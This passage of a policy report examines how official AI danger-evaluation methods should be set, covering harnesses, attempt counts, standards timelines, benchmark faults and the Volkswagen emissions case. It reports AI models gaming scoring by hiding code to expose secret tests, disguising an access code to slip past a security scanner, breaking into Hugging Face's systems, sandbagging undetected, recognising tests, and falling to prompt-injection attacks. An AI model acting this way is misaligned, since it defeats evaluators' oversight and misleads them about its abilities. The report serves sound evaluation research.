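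Developers can make tests more realistic by building them from records of real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had two models, Astra and Sol, each produce a new ending. Another AI model simulated the software tools. An automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. To check realism, OpenAI had a model compare each new Astra ending with the original record and pick the real one. It picked the new ending 42.6 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected if the two were indistinguishable.

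An outsider could not build this test without the developer's private records. But OpenAI also designed the monitor and the severity scale, and it warns that its employees' work differs from outside use. An official method could define serious misbehaviour and require developers to run tests of this kind and publish the realism score, but the developers would still supply the data.

### How many attempts to allow

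The number of attempts counted can change a result as much as any change in the model. The formula behind pass@5 extends to any number of attempts. If *p* is the chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. A model with a 2 per cent chance per attempt therefore has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts.

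Repeated attempts also matter when testing safeguards. Gray Swan, a company that builds tools for attacking AI systems, tested whether instructions hidden in material an agent reads could make the agent do something harmful, such as steal data. With 15 attempts per scenario, the attacks succeeded an estimated 27.0 per cent of the time against Sol and 8.5 per cent against Astra. A 2 per cent chance of success on each attempt would produce a result close to Sol's.

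The formula applies to one task at a time, so models with the same average score can pose very different risks. For example, two models can both score 2 per cent when given one attempt at each task. If the first has a 2 per cent chance on every task, it will succeed on about 87 per cent of them when given 100 attempts at each. If the second always solves 2 tasks in 100 and never solves the others, its score will stay at 2 per cent. Someone with time to keep trying would therefore gain far more from the first model.

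Any choice of *k*, the number of attempts allowed, reflects an assumption about the person misusing the model. A novice growing a pathogen may lose weeks on each failed attempt, so a small *k* is realistic. A hacker whose program checks whether an attack worked can try thousands of times. The choice therefore depends on the risk model, and an official body's access to intelligence about real attackers would help in developing one.

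Testers can also report results for a range of attempts instead of choosing a single number. In one test of Astra's safeguards, OpenAI reports how the model's success at resisting attacks changes with the number of attempts. A standard could require developers to publish the whole curve for every dangerous ability, and regulators could then decide which number of attempts matters.

### The software around the model

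A harness can change a score even more. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games in which a model must work out the rules for itself. It does not test for danger, but it shows the effect of a harness unusually clearly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model kept losing track of what it had learned. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

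When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested it both ways. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep, while the Provider Adapter uses the developer's own memory features. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives scores for several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

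| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with the other. Adding a fixed correction would not convert scores from one harness to the other, because reasoning effort made a large difference with the Standard harness and almost none with the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, Astra did worse at low effort than with no reasoning.

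According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter harness shows what a model can do with the features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores, but readers can still mix them up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, although the scores came from different harnesses.

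For a danger test, the higher score is usually more relevant because a determined attacker will use the best software available. This supports involving the developer, since an outside tester might not know which settings a model needs. OpenAI says it had found at least once before that a low public score was caused by a generic harness discarding the model's reasoning.

But OpenAI had a commercial reason to look for those settings, because a low score on a famous benchmark made its model look bad. A low score on the pathogen test makes a model look safe, so developers have the opposite incentive, and an outside author should require them to look for such settings.

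### How to count cheating

Testers also have to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) faced this problem in June when it tried to measure Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness. On one task, it hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the secret tests used for scoring, and on another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

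METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Not given; beyond METR's reliable range |

METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, measures what the model achieves within the rules. It may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it honestly. Counting cheating as success gives a model the same credit for breaking the scoring system as for doing the work. Discarding the runs left METR with no data on several long tasks, which helps explain why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work.

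Suppose a law required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above, say, 40 hours. Sol would fall below the limit under METR's usual rule and above it under either alternative. METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

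An outside body could fix the counting rule before the test, but applying the rule is harder. Testers have to recognise forms of cheating that nobody listed in advance. METR also believes that prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI helped by giving METR access to Sol's raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem.

### Models that recognise a test

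AI models can learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it, which researchers call evaluation awareness. By contrast, a valve works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, and the cars that behaved differently during emissions tests did so only because engineers had programmed them to.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models can distinguish tests from real use. They collected 746 records, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which kind each record was. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest closed model from each of three developers scored higher than its predecessors.

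A model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the possibility unprompted, so evaluators also look for mentions of testing in its chain of thought. Li and colleagues report that in 2025, Apollo found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of its test runs for scheming, or secretly working against the developer's aims. They also report that Anthropic saw the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rise from 20 to 80 per cent during training. In 2026, Apollo found such reasoning in 41.1 per cent of samples from Astra and 27.7 per cent from the older GPT-5.5 at the same effort setting. At Astra's maximum effort, the rate was 50.6 per cent.

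Apollo had only three days to test Astra, and the model showed high rates of awareness that it was being tested. Apollo therefore believed that the model's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. Another evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a different model because that model appeared to recognise the test, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026).

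Models probably recognize tests more often than their chains of thought show. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that internal activity in all six models it studied differed between test prompts and prompts from real use. A model may therefore register the difference without mentioning it.

Sources agree less about how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, this has little effect on what they do. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its work would be graded, but that this apparently affected its behaviour only modestly. OpenAI, however, says that awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of some alignment evaluations.

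Experiments that alter a model's internal activity can provide more direct evidence. When Anthropic suppressed the signals associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, particularly cooperation with misuse. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's two explanations. The model may be more willing to help with misuse in real life than the tests suggest, or asking whether a request is a test may be part of how it recognises misuse, in which case the same caution would protect real users too.

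Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity simulation, Astra often considered whether its surroundings were fake and sometimes correctly identified flaws in them. If it attacks outside targets only when it has correctly concluded that they are not real, the test is much weaker evidence of danger. The institute was still investigating this when OpenAI published the card. It noted that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their limits. So a model's claim that a target is fake is not enough to excuse attacking it.

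OpenAI partly checked whether awareness of being tested affected its coding replay by excluding every case in which either model mentioned being tested. In the remaining cases, Astra had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53 per cent fewer across all cases. This makes it less likely that the awareness the models mentioned explains the improvement, but the check could not exclude cases in which a model was aware of being tested and did not say so.

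Evaluation awareness strengthens the case for having an outsider set the method, because a developer might accept a reassuring result without asking whether the model had recognised the test. But the best checks involve altering the model's internal activity or replaying private records, and an outsider usually cannot do either without the developer's help.

### Deliberate underperformance and attacks on the scoring

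A model that recognises a test could also fail it on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. On the pathogen test, sandbagging would make a dangerous model look harmless. OpenAI found that when it instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without its monitors detecting it. Monitoring alone therefore cannot guarantee that a low score is genuine, although the finding does not show that Astra underperforms without being told to.

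The sampling formula does not help if a model withholds an ability in every test run, because even a million runs would not show whether it would use that ability elsewhere. Testers need other evidence, such as whether the score fits the model's results in related subjects or rises sharply after further training. An official method could require these comparisons, but testers would need the developer's cooperation to make them.

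Agents can also target the scoring system instead of doing the task. OpenAI's long-running internal model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to a problem, and tried to recover them from the evaluation's servers. When a security scanner blocked it, the model split an access code into two disguised pieces and rejoined them later so that the scanner would not detect the whole code.

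Trying harder to bring out a model's abilities may make it more likely to exploit loopholes in a task. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a weak tendency for models to do this more often at higher reasoning effort, although the size of the effect varied widely between models. A method that requires maximum reasoning effort may therefore also need closer checks for cheating.

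OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July. OpenAI then built an evaluation to measure this behaviour. It gave models extremely difficult hacking problems and placed an easier but forbidden route to an answer in the surrounding software. At maximum effort, the model Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden route in 55.4 per cent of cases. Another model, Astra, never did, and it solved the real problem in 1.3 per cent of cases.

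That looks like a clear improvement, but OpenAI cautions that the test covers only two planted services in unusually hard challenges. OpenAI also found that Astra often reasoned about how it was being graded or monitored, mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. METR expects results like these to become harder to interpret. It was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, and said it might become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to evade detection.

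Some evaluators are less pessimistic. Mallen told NPR there was fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Conrad Stosz, of the non-profit Transluce, said evaluation results were still among the best evidence about a model's safety. A flawed test can still reveal a serious danger, though passing it does not prove that a model is safe.

### Fixing the procedure

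An official method can fix the procedure for choosing a test's settings, even if the best settings differ between models. For example, researchers selected five questions that worked well on one model, GPT-4.1, and used them to measure evaluation awareness in every other model they tested. Li and colleagues later found that this fixed set could underestimate a model's awareness by up to 0.08 on the AUROC scale.

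They instead tried all 21,699 combinations of up to five questions from a list of 20. They applied the same rule to every model, choosing the combination that worked best on a fifth of the records and then checking it on records that had played no part in the choice. The chosen questions differed between models. In a trial with four models, this method worked better than the fixed set for three and about as well for the fourth. Nobody could have known beforehand which models the fixed set would suit.

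A standard for the pathogen test could work the same way. It would require a minimum range of prompts and tools, and separate tuning questions from scoring questions, as the international network advises. The developer would supply the settings it uses in its own products. OpenAI did something similar when it gave METR a guide to setting up its coding harness for outside evaluators.

Two competent testers could follow the same procedure and end up with different settings, which would make their scores less comparable. Regulators could follow ARC Prize and ask for two results, one from a common harness for comparing models and one from the strongest available harness for deciding whether a release is safe. Getting both would cost more, but a result from the common harness alone could badly understate a danger.

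A demanding procedure also takes time, and developers currently control how much time outside testers get. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biology capabilities, agreed to five business days of testing on Astra but received four, so it reduced the scope of its assessment. NPR notes that under AEF-1, a voluntary standard several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A standard that requires strong elicitation would therefore have to guarantee outside testers enough time with the model.

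## Whether official methods can keep pace with the models

Even a sound evaluation procedure needs a set of tasks, and models can improve enough within months to make those tasks too easy. A formal standard usually takes years to write. Opponents of official methods can therefore argue that a committee's tests will always be out of date by the time it approves them. This argument is strong for the tasks but much weaker for the rest of an evaluation method, which changes more slowly.

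### How long a test lasts

FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems written by expert mathematicians and run by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. Tier 4, the most difficult part, came out in July 2025 with 50 problems, and the best model at launch solved about 5 per cent of them. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected set of 43 problems in September 2026, about 14 months after the launch, and that Epoch declared the tier saturated. Epoch normally scores models on the 41 problems it keeps private, so Astra apparently missed one.

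ARC-AGI-3, the set of puzzle games, is becoming outdated even faster. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5 per cent. By 3 September, Astra had scored 62.7 per cent with the Standard harness.

Both benchmarks exist to rank models, not to test for danger, so they stop being useful when the best models get nearly everything right. A danger test has to show whether a model has crossed a threshold, which need not change when models improve. If a laboratory study found that a model doubled novices' success with a pathogen, that finding would matter as much in 2028 as in 2026.

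The cheaper substitutes for such a study become less informative as models improve. A low score on a written virology test is fairly good evidence that a model could not help much. A high score is harder to interpret, and Claude Mythos 5.1 already scores far above the experts' average on one such test. Once every new model does so, the test can no longer separate dangerous models from harmless ones. A regulator would then have to find a harder test or treat all new models as dangerous, which would at least err on the side of caution.

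### How long a standard takes

According to training material from Standards Norway, an ISO committee has 24 months by default to produce a draft for national members to vote on, and up to 36 months to publish the standard. The shortest path takes nine months, but it skips the stages in which experts build the draft together, so it suits a text that is nearly finished when submitted. ISO's project planner measures these periods from the date members approve the proposal, and that vote usually adds another 12 weeks.

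National members then have three months to comment and vote on the draft. It passes if two-thirds of the committee's participating members approve and no more than a quarter of all votes are negative, as ISO explains. After publication, members review standards every five years and technical specifications, which are less formal, every three, according to Critical Catalyst's *ISO Standards lifecycle*.

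The European AI standards have taken longer than ISO's default timeline. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) records that the two bodies missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025.

CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) sets out the emergency measures they adopted that October. A small group of experts already active in the work would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft did well in the public enquiry, the stage at which national members and others comment, it could skip the final vote. Any comments would then have to wait for the next edition. Several members of the technical committee warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS.

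The first standard, EN 18286, came out in July 2026. It took legal effect on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert), about 41 months after the Commission's request. The other standards were still in development that month. The draft on risk management had reached the enquiry stage only in May, according to the cover of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026).

| Event | Time taken |
|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3: best score rises from 0.5% to 62.7% | Under 6 months |
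| ISO standard, shortest path | 9 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4: best score rises from about 5% to 97.6% | About 14 months |
| ISO standard, default path | Up to 36 months |
| First AI Act standard, from request to legal effect | About 41 months |

EN 18286 is also a management standard. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control across a system's life cycle, so it contains no test that a better model could make obsolete. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ten areas in the request, including data quality, human oversight and cybersecurity, but none is a test of whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

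As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. If it did so in January 2027 and the work took as long as it did for EN 18286, the first standard would take effect in June 2030. The work might go faster, because the Code of Practice already covers some of the same topics and could serve as a first draft.

In a newsletter on the delay, Smith blames the complexity of the work, the size and diversity of the committee, and the novelty of the requirements. Regulators were asking for standards in areas with no established state of the art. New voting rules could help with a large committee, but they cannot supply methods that don't yet exist. Smith also notes that standards are often late in Europe, where the revision of one cement standard has gone on for more than a decade. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk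 systems* reports that the Commission also missed its own deadline for that guidance.

The delay eventually led the EU to change the law. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late standards and late national arrangements for supervision as reasons compliance had become more burdensome than expected. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) stresses that these dates apply whether or not the standards are ready, so companies could still face the duties without them.

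Developers of general-purpose models got no such postponement. Their duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since August 2026. No harmonised standard exists for them either, but they had the Code of Practice. A legislature that ties a duty to an official method risks delaying the duty whenever the method is late. It can reduce that risk by giving companies another way to comply until the method is ready.

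### Faults in the tests themselves

Some tests are flawed from the start. SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 real faults from open-source software and runs automatic checks on its repairs. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of these problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138, or about 82, had checks that rejected correct repairs. The rate for the whole benchmark is probably lower because of how OpenAI chose the problems, but 82 problems are still 16 per cent of it. OpenAI also found that frontier models had seen some of the problems in training.

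FrontierMath had a similar problem. In May 2026 Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked the flags, Epoch released a new version in June that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all problems. In Tier 4 it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If each of those 19 faults had caused Epoch to reject a right answer, a perfect model could have scored no more than 62 per cent on the original Tier 4.

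Epoch AI had already found two faulty Tier 4 problems in January, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. One fault was in its own grading program. When Epoch regraded the old answers, it found that five model configurations had solved that problem.

In a danger test, a model that has seen the questions in training scores too high and looks more dangerous than it is, while scoring that rejects correct answers lowers the score and can make a dangerous model look safe. Anthropic worried about the second fault when it planned to drop its DNA-screening test. A regulator should check for that fault first, because the developer has little reason to complain about a test that makes its model look harmless.

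OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified, which supports the argument that developers know these tests best. But a developer's endorsement is poor evidence that a test is sound. OpenAI had helped to create SWE-bench Verified, and it recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor before another of its audits in 2026 found faults in that too. It also funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it.

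Official adoption would not have improved these tests, and it could have made them harder to correct. Epoch published its corrected set about a month after it announced the review. If the set had been part of a formal standard, the corrections would normally have had to go back through a committee. An official body can reduce this risk by checking a test before adopting it. If 42 per cent of the problems in a set are faulty, a random sample of ten has a 99.6 per cent chance of including at least one faulty problem. If only 5 per cent are faulty, reviewers need to check 59 problems to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one.

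### What the public tests cover

An official body could save years by adopting existing tests, if they measure the right things. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined whether well-known public benchmarks cover the risks in the EU's Code of Practice. They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google to find the benchmarks that developers commonly use. They chose five of these and added the newer Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions.

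The Code lists 13 capabilities, such as carrying out cyber attacks, and nine propensities, such as making things up. Human experts labelled 597 of the questions with the capabilities and propensities each one tested. The researchers compared three AI models' labels with the experts' and used the best performer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to label the full set. Its agreement with the experts, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.75 on capabilities and 0.82 on propensities, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

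On average, 61.6 per cent of a benchmark's relevant questions tested a model's tendency to make things up. The researchers also judged which capabilities and propensities contribute to each of the Code's four main risks, and counted the questions for each.

| Risk in the Code | Questions that bear on it | Share of all questions | Questions on the central ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating or deceiving people |
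| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 on knowledge of such weapons |
| Cyber attacks | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 on offensive cyber skills |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading oversight, copying or improving itself, or automating AI research |

Even the 0.4 per cent for loss of control overstates the coverage. Of the 844 questions, 813 fall under "misalignment with human intent", and Prandi and colleagues found that most of these test knowledge of ethical theories from philosophy exams. A model could answer them all correctly and still disobey its operators. The other 31 questions, out of nearly 195,000 in total, cover autonomy, self-reasoning and seeking power.

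The choice of benchmarks explains part of this result. Five of the six mainly test knowledge, reasoning or truthfulness, and the sixth tests social bias. The researchers' survey found that OpenAI and Anthropic both used a biology test from SecureBio, but it was not among the six. The researchers also left out confidential evaluations by groups such as METR and Apollo, and they acknowledge that their sample does not cover every safety test. Apollo's test for falsified data labels and METR's assessment of automated AI research both address loss of control, so the zeros do not mean that nobody tests for it.

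The finding still matters for an official standard-setter, which in 2025 could not have covered the Code's most serious risks by giving legal force to a handful of well-known benchmarks. It would have needed tests from developers, specialist evaluators or AI institutes, and outsiders could not inspect many of those tests. Prandi and colleagues suggest building a set of specialised benchmarks for the neglected abilities. They also advise regulators not to rely too heavily on benchmark scores and to accept a range of evidence, including monitoring in use and attempts to break a model's safeguards.

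### Revising the method faster

Hassabis proposed revising official tests perhaps every quarter. That would have been fast enough for both benchmarks above, since ARC-AGI-3 would have had at least one revision before Astra's result, and Tier 4 would have had about four. But ISO's vote on a draft alone takes a quarter, so no ordinary standards committee could work that fast. A legislature would have to give some smaller body the authority to change the tests by itself.

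Frequent revision also makes it harder to compare models over time, as happened when Anthropic updated its virology test. Testers can keep scores comparable by running older models on the new test, which requires the developer to keep those models available, or by reusing some of the old questions, which makes those questions more likely to leak.

Held-out tests deal with leaks, but they do not prevent saturation, as Tier 4 shows. They can also hide faults. Epoch has published only 12 of FrontierMath's 338 problems, so few outsiders could have noticed the errors in the rest. An official body with a secret test would need reviewers independent of the people who wrote it, and perhaps a way for developers to challenge a score without seeing every question.

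A standing board of the kind that Manheim and colleagues want could respond to a new type of model within weeks, partly because it would be small. Under the European emergency measures, CEN and CENELEC likewise gained time by giving the drafts to a few people already active in the committee. Relying on so few people may favour the large companies that can pay for such work, so a board would need rules about who can sit on it.

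### A standard in layers

Standard-setters could also separate the parts of a method that change slowly from those that change quickly. A formal standard would specify what a report must contain, how to calculate uncertainty, the minimum elicitation testers must do, and when they must stop using a test. A standing board would explain how those rules apply to new kinds of models. The tasks would be in a separate collection that an AI institute or approved evaluators could change at any time.

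In the pathogen example, the standard might require evaluators to recruit enough novices to detect a doubling in their success, test a model without safeguards, and write a rule in advance for deciding when a result is inconclusive. None of these requirements would have become outdated between 2025 and 2026. The board could say whether novices may use a software agent that searches scientific papers for them. The institute would choose the laboratory exercises and replace any that had leaked.

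Elicitation is the hardest part to set in advance. Epoch's instructions for FrontierMath let a model read and write up to one million tokens (small pieces of text) per problem. They also refer to "typical commodity hardware for the year 2025". A token limit like this may be generous at first and restrictive a year later, when models can make good use of much longer attempts. A standard could instead set a minimum that rises with the technology, by requiring at least as many tokens, tools and attempts as the developer offers its best customers.

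The standard could also specify what triggers a change of tasks. For example, an institute might have to replace a set of questions when models from three developers score above the experts' average, or when a check of a random sample finds too many faults. Triggers would avoid needless revisions in a quiet year and allow quick ones in a year like 2026. They would also make it harder for an institute to keep or drop a test to benefit a favoured company.

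This arrangement shifts considerable power to whoever chooses the tasks. The Commission can examine the text of a standard before giving it legal effect, but it cannot examine tasks that an institute has yet to write. If a developer follows the standard and an institute later introduces a badly designed exercise, a court will have to decide whether the developer still benefits from the presumption of conformity. The tasks would need their own safeguards, such as a dated record of every change, independent reviewers and a right of appeal, because the standard would otherwise give official authority to tests that few people had checked.

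### Staff, computing and access

Writing a formal standard depends more on people than on machines, and standards committees rely heavily on volunteers. According to the European Commission, its fellowship programme for information-technology standards has given over €7 million to more than 900 experts, an average of roughly €8,000 each. That might cover travel and some weeks of work, but it could not replace a salary for an expert who spends years on a committee. An official body that wants more academics and charities on its committees would have to pay them much more.

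Writing new tasks requires a larger permanent staff. To use invented figures, an institute might replace 50 tasks in one subject every quarter, with each task taking one specialist two weeks to write and a second specialist one week to check. That is 150 weeks of work in a 13-week quarter, or about 12 full-time specialists. Covering the Code's four main risks would take almost 50. A government could afford this, but it would compete with developers for many of the same people.

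Running the tests takes even more people. Under the AEF-1 standard, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 working days, or four weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. An institute with one team could not have finished evaluating the first before the second came out, and it would also have had other developers' models to test. US government evaluators had completed more than 40 assessments by May 2026, which would have taken a single team just over three years at 20 working days each.

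Computing costs depend on the type of test. FrontierMath has 338 problems, so a model that used its full allowance of one million tokens on each would use 338 million tokens per run. At an assumed price of $20 per million tokens, one run would cost about $6,800 and ten would cost about $68,000, which a national institute can easily afford. Further training to draw out hidden abilities, or thousands of runs of a task that lasts for hours, could cost far more and would often require the developer's own equipment.

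Test writers at an official institute need to try their tasks on the newest models, including unreleased ones, to find out whether the tasks are still hard enough. A developer or its government can refuse that access, however much funding the institute has. An institute that can use only public models will tend to write tests for the previous generation. To keep a held-out test secret, an institute must also run the questions without leaving a copy on the developer's servers, either under a contract that forbids the developer from keeping them or on computers that the institute controls.

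Writing the formal part of a standard requires much less access to models. A committee can decide how to report uncertainty without using an unreleased model, so it could have continued that work when British testers lost access in September 2026. But the institute that supplied the committee's test tasks could not have tried new ones on the latest models until access resumed.

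## What other industries show about who writes the test

Regulators have required tests of cars, aircraft and banks for decades. They wrote some of the methods themselves and left others to companies, and both kinds have failed. The failures are well documented, and there is some evidence about which remedies worked.

### Nine regimes compared

Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Public vs Private Bodies*, compared nine auditing regimes, eight in the United States and one in the EU. They divided an audit into developing the rules, collecting evidence and judging it, then looked at which of these steps involved a public body and whether that varied by industry.

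They scored each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on seven factors, using a published figure or document as a proxy for each factor. They used the UK's National Risk Register for harm to third parties and official classification rules for the sensitivity of the information. The other factors were the uncertainty of the risk, the cost of checking a company's claims, the rarity of the auditors' skills, public attention and market concentration.

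| Regime | Average score | Steps involving the regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity of nuclear plants | 2.66 | All three |
| Aircraft | 2.43 | All three |
| Medical software | 2.29 | All three |
| Large online platforms (EU) | 2.00 | All three |
| Cybersecurity of defence contractors | 1.86 | Two |
| Cybersecurity of power grids | 1.86 | Developing the rules |
| Ratings of financial securities | 1.50 | Developing the rules |
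| Radio devices | 1.43 | Developing the rules |
| Company accounts | 1.43 | Developing the rules |

Public bodies do more where the possible harm is severe, the information is sensitive and a company's claims are expensive to check. This is somewhat less efficient. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can examine a limited number of aircraft designs, but no agency could easily test every new radio device, so private auditors do most of that testing.

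The pattern comes from only nine cases and some rough scores. Stein and colleagues measured public attention, for example, by the number of Google News results. "Cyber security nuclear plant" returned 43 million and "radio frequency device" about 40,000, so the choice of search words probably affected the scores. They did not measure whether any regime caught more faults than another, but assumed, following earlier work on governance, that a regime works well when the auditor's strengths suit the risk.

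The study mainly concerns who runs and judges audits, and Thurnherr and colleagues had to extend its argument to cover who writes the tests. But the last column of the table is relevant to that question, since it shows that regulators help to develop the rules in at least eight of the nine regimes, including four in which they do neither of the other steps. (For defence contractors, the study does not specify which two steps involve the regulator.) Governments have apparently been much more willing to let private firms run audits than to let them write all the rules.

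However, "developing" covers any rules for the audited companies or their auditors, and a regulator can write such rules without choosing any tests. The study is therefore stronger evidence for a public role in setting requirements than for official test methods.

Stein and colleagues could only give a range for advanced AI's average score, from 1.7, between securities ratings and defence contractors, to 2.86, above nuclear plants. The score depends mostly on how dangerous and concentrated one expects the industry to be. They recommend that public bodies take a direct part in tests that cover critical risks and need access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors could handle company governance and simple benchmarks under public oversight. They expect public bodies, private auditors and developers to write the methods for all of these together.

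That division would still need a large public staff. Stein and colleagues estimate that about 1,800 people do this kind of work on US aviation and 1,200 on medical devices, compared with fewer than 30 on company accounts. Scaling such figures by industry revenue, they suggest a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of people for AI. They acknowledge that revenue is a poor guide to the number of audits, so the figure is rough.

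### Volkswagen and the laboratory test

Volkswagen cheated on a test that public authorities had written. Manufacturers had to show that a car's exhaust stayed within legal limits while the car ran on a kind of treadmill in a laboratory. *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency, explains that Volkswagen's software detected tests and turned on the full emissions controls only while they were under way. In ordinary driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, a group of harmful pollutants. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. The European Court of Auditors' *The EU's response to the "dieselgate" scandal* (2019) puts the worldwide total at 11 million.

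The fixed procedure made the fraud easier because engineers knew in advance what a test would look like. Researchers exposed it by testing cars on the road instead of in the laboratory. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit, commissioned West Virginia University to test three diesel cars, and Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014) drove them over varied routes with portable measuring equipment. One Volkswagen exceeded the US emissions limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by a factor of 5 to 20, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015).

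Dan Carder of West Virginia University said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that a gap of three to four times between road and laboratory emissions would not have surprised the researchers. The United States had no standard for testing cars on the road, so the results did not in themselves prove a violation, but they gave regulators a reason to investigate. CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations* confirms that the EPA and CARB, California's air regulator, found the software after the university's work raised questions.

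Slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) record an award of about $69,000 for the study, just over a third of the budget they had proposed. Volkswagen later agreed to pay a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and $1.5 billion to settle civil claims.

The European Commission's research centre warned in 2011 that cars emitted significantly more nitrogen oxides on the road than in the laboratory. The Commission started looking for a solution, but much of the new legislation came only after the Volkswagen emissions scandal broke in 2015.

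A fixed test can also become less accurate without any illegal software, as carmakers get much better at passing it than at reducing emissions. Official carbon dioxide figures for new European cars fell by almost 31 per cent between 2001 and 2016, while estimated emissions on the road fell by only 9 per cent. Real emissions were about 7 per cent above the official figure in 2001 and about 40 per cent above it in 2016.

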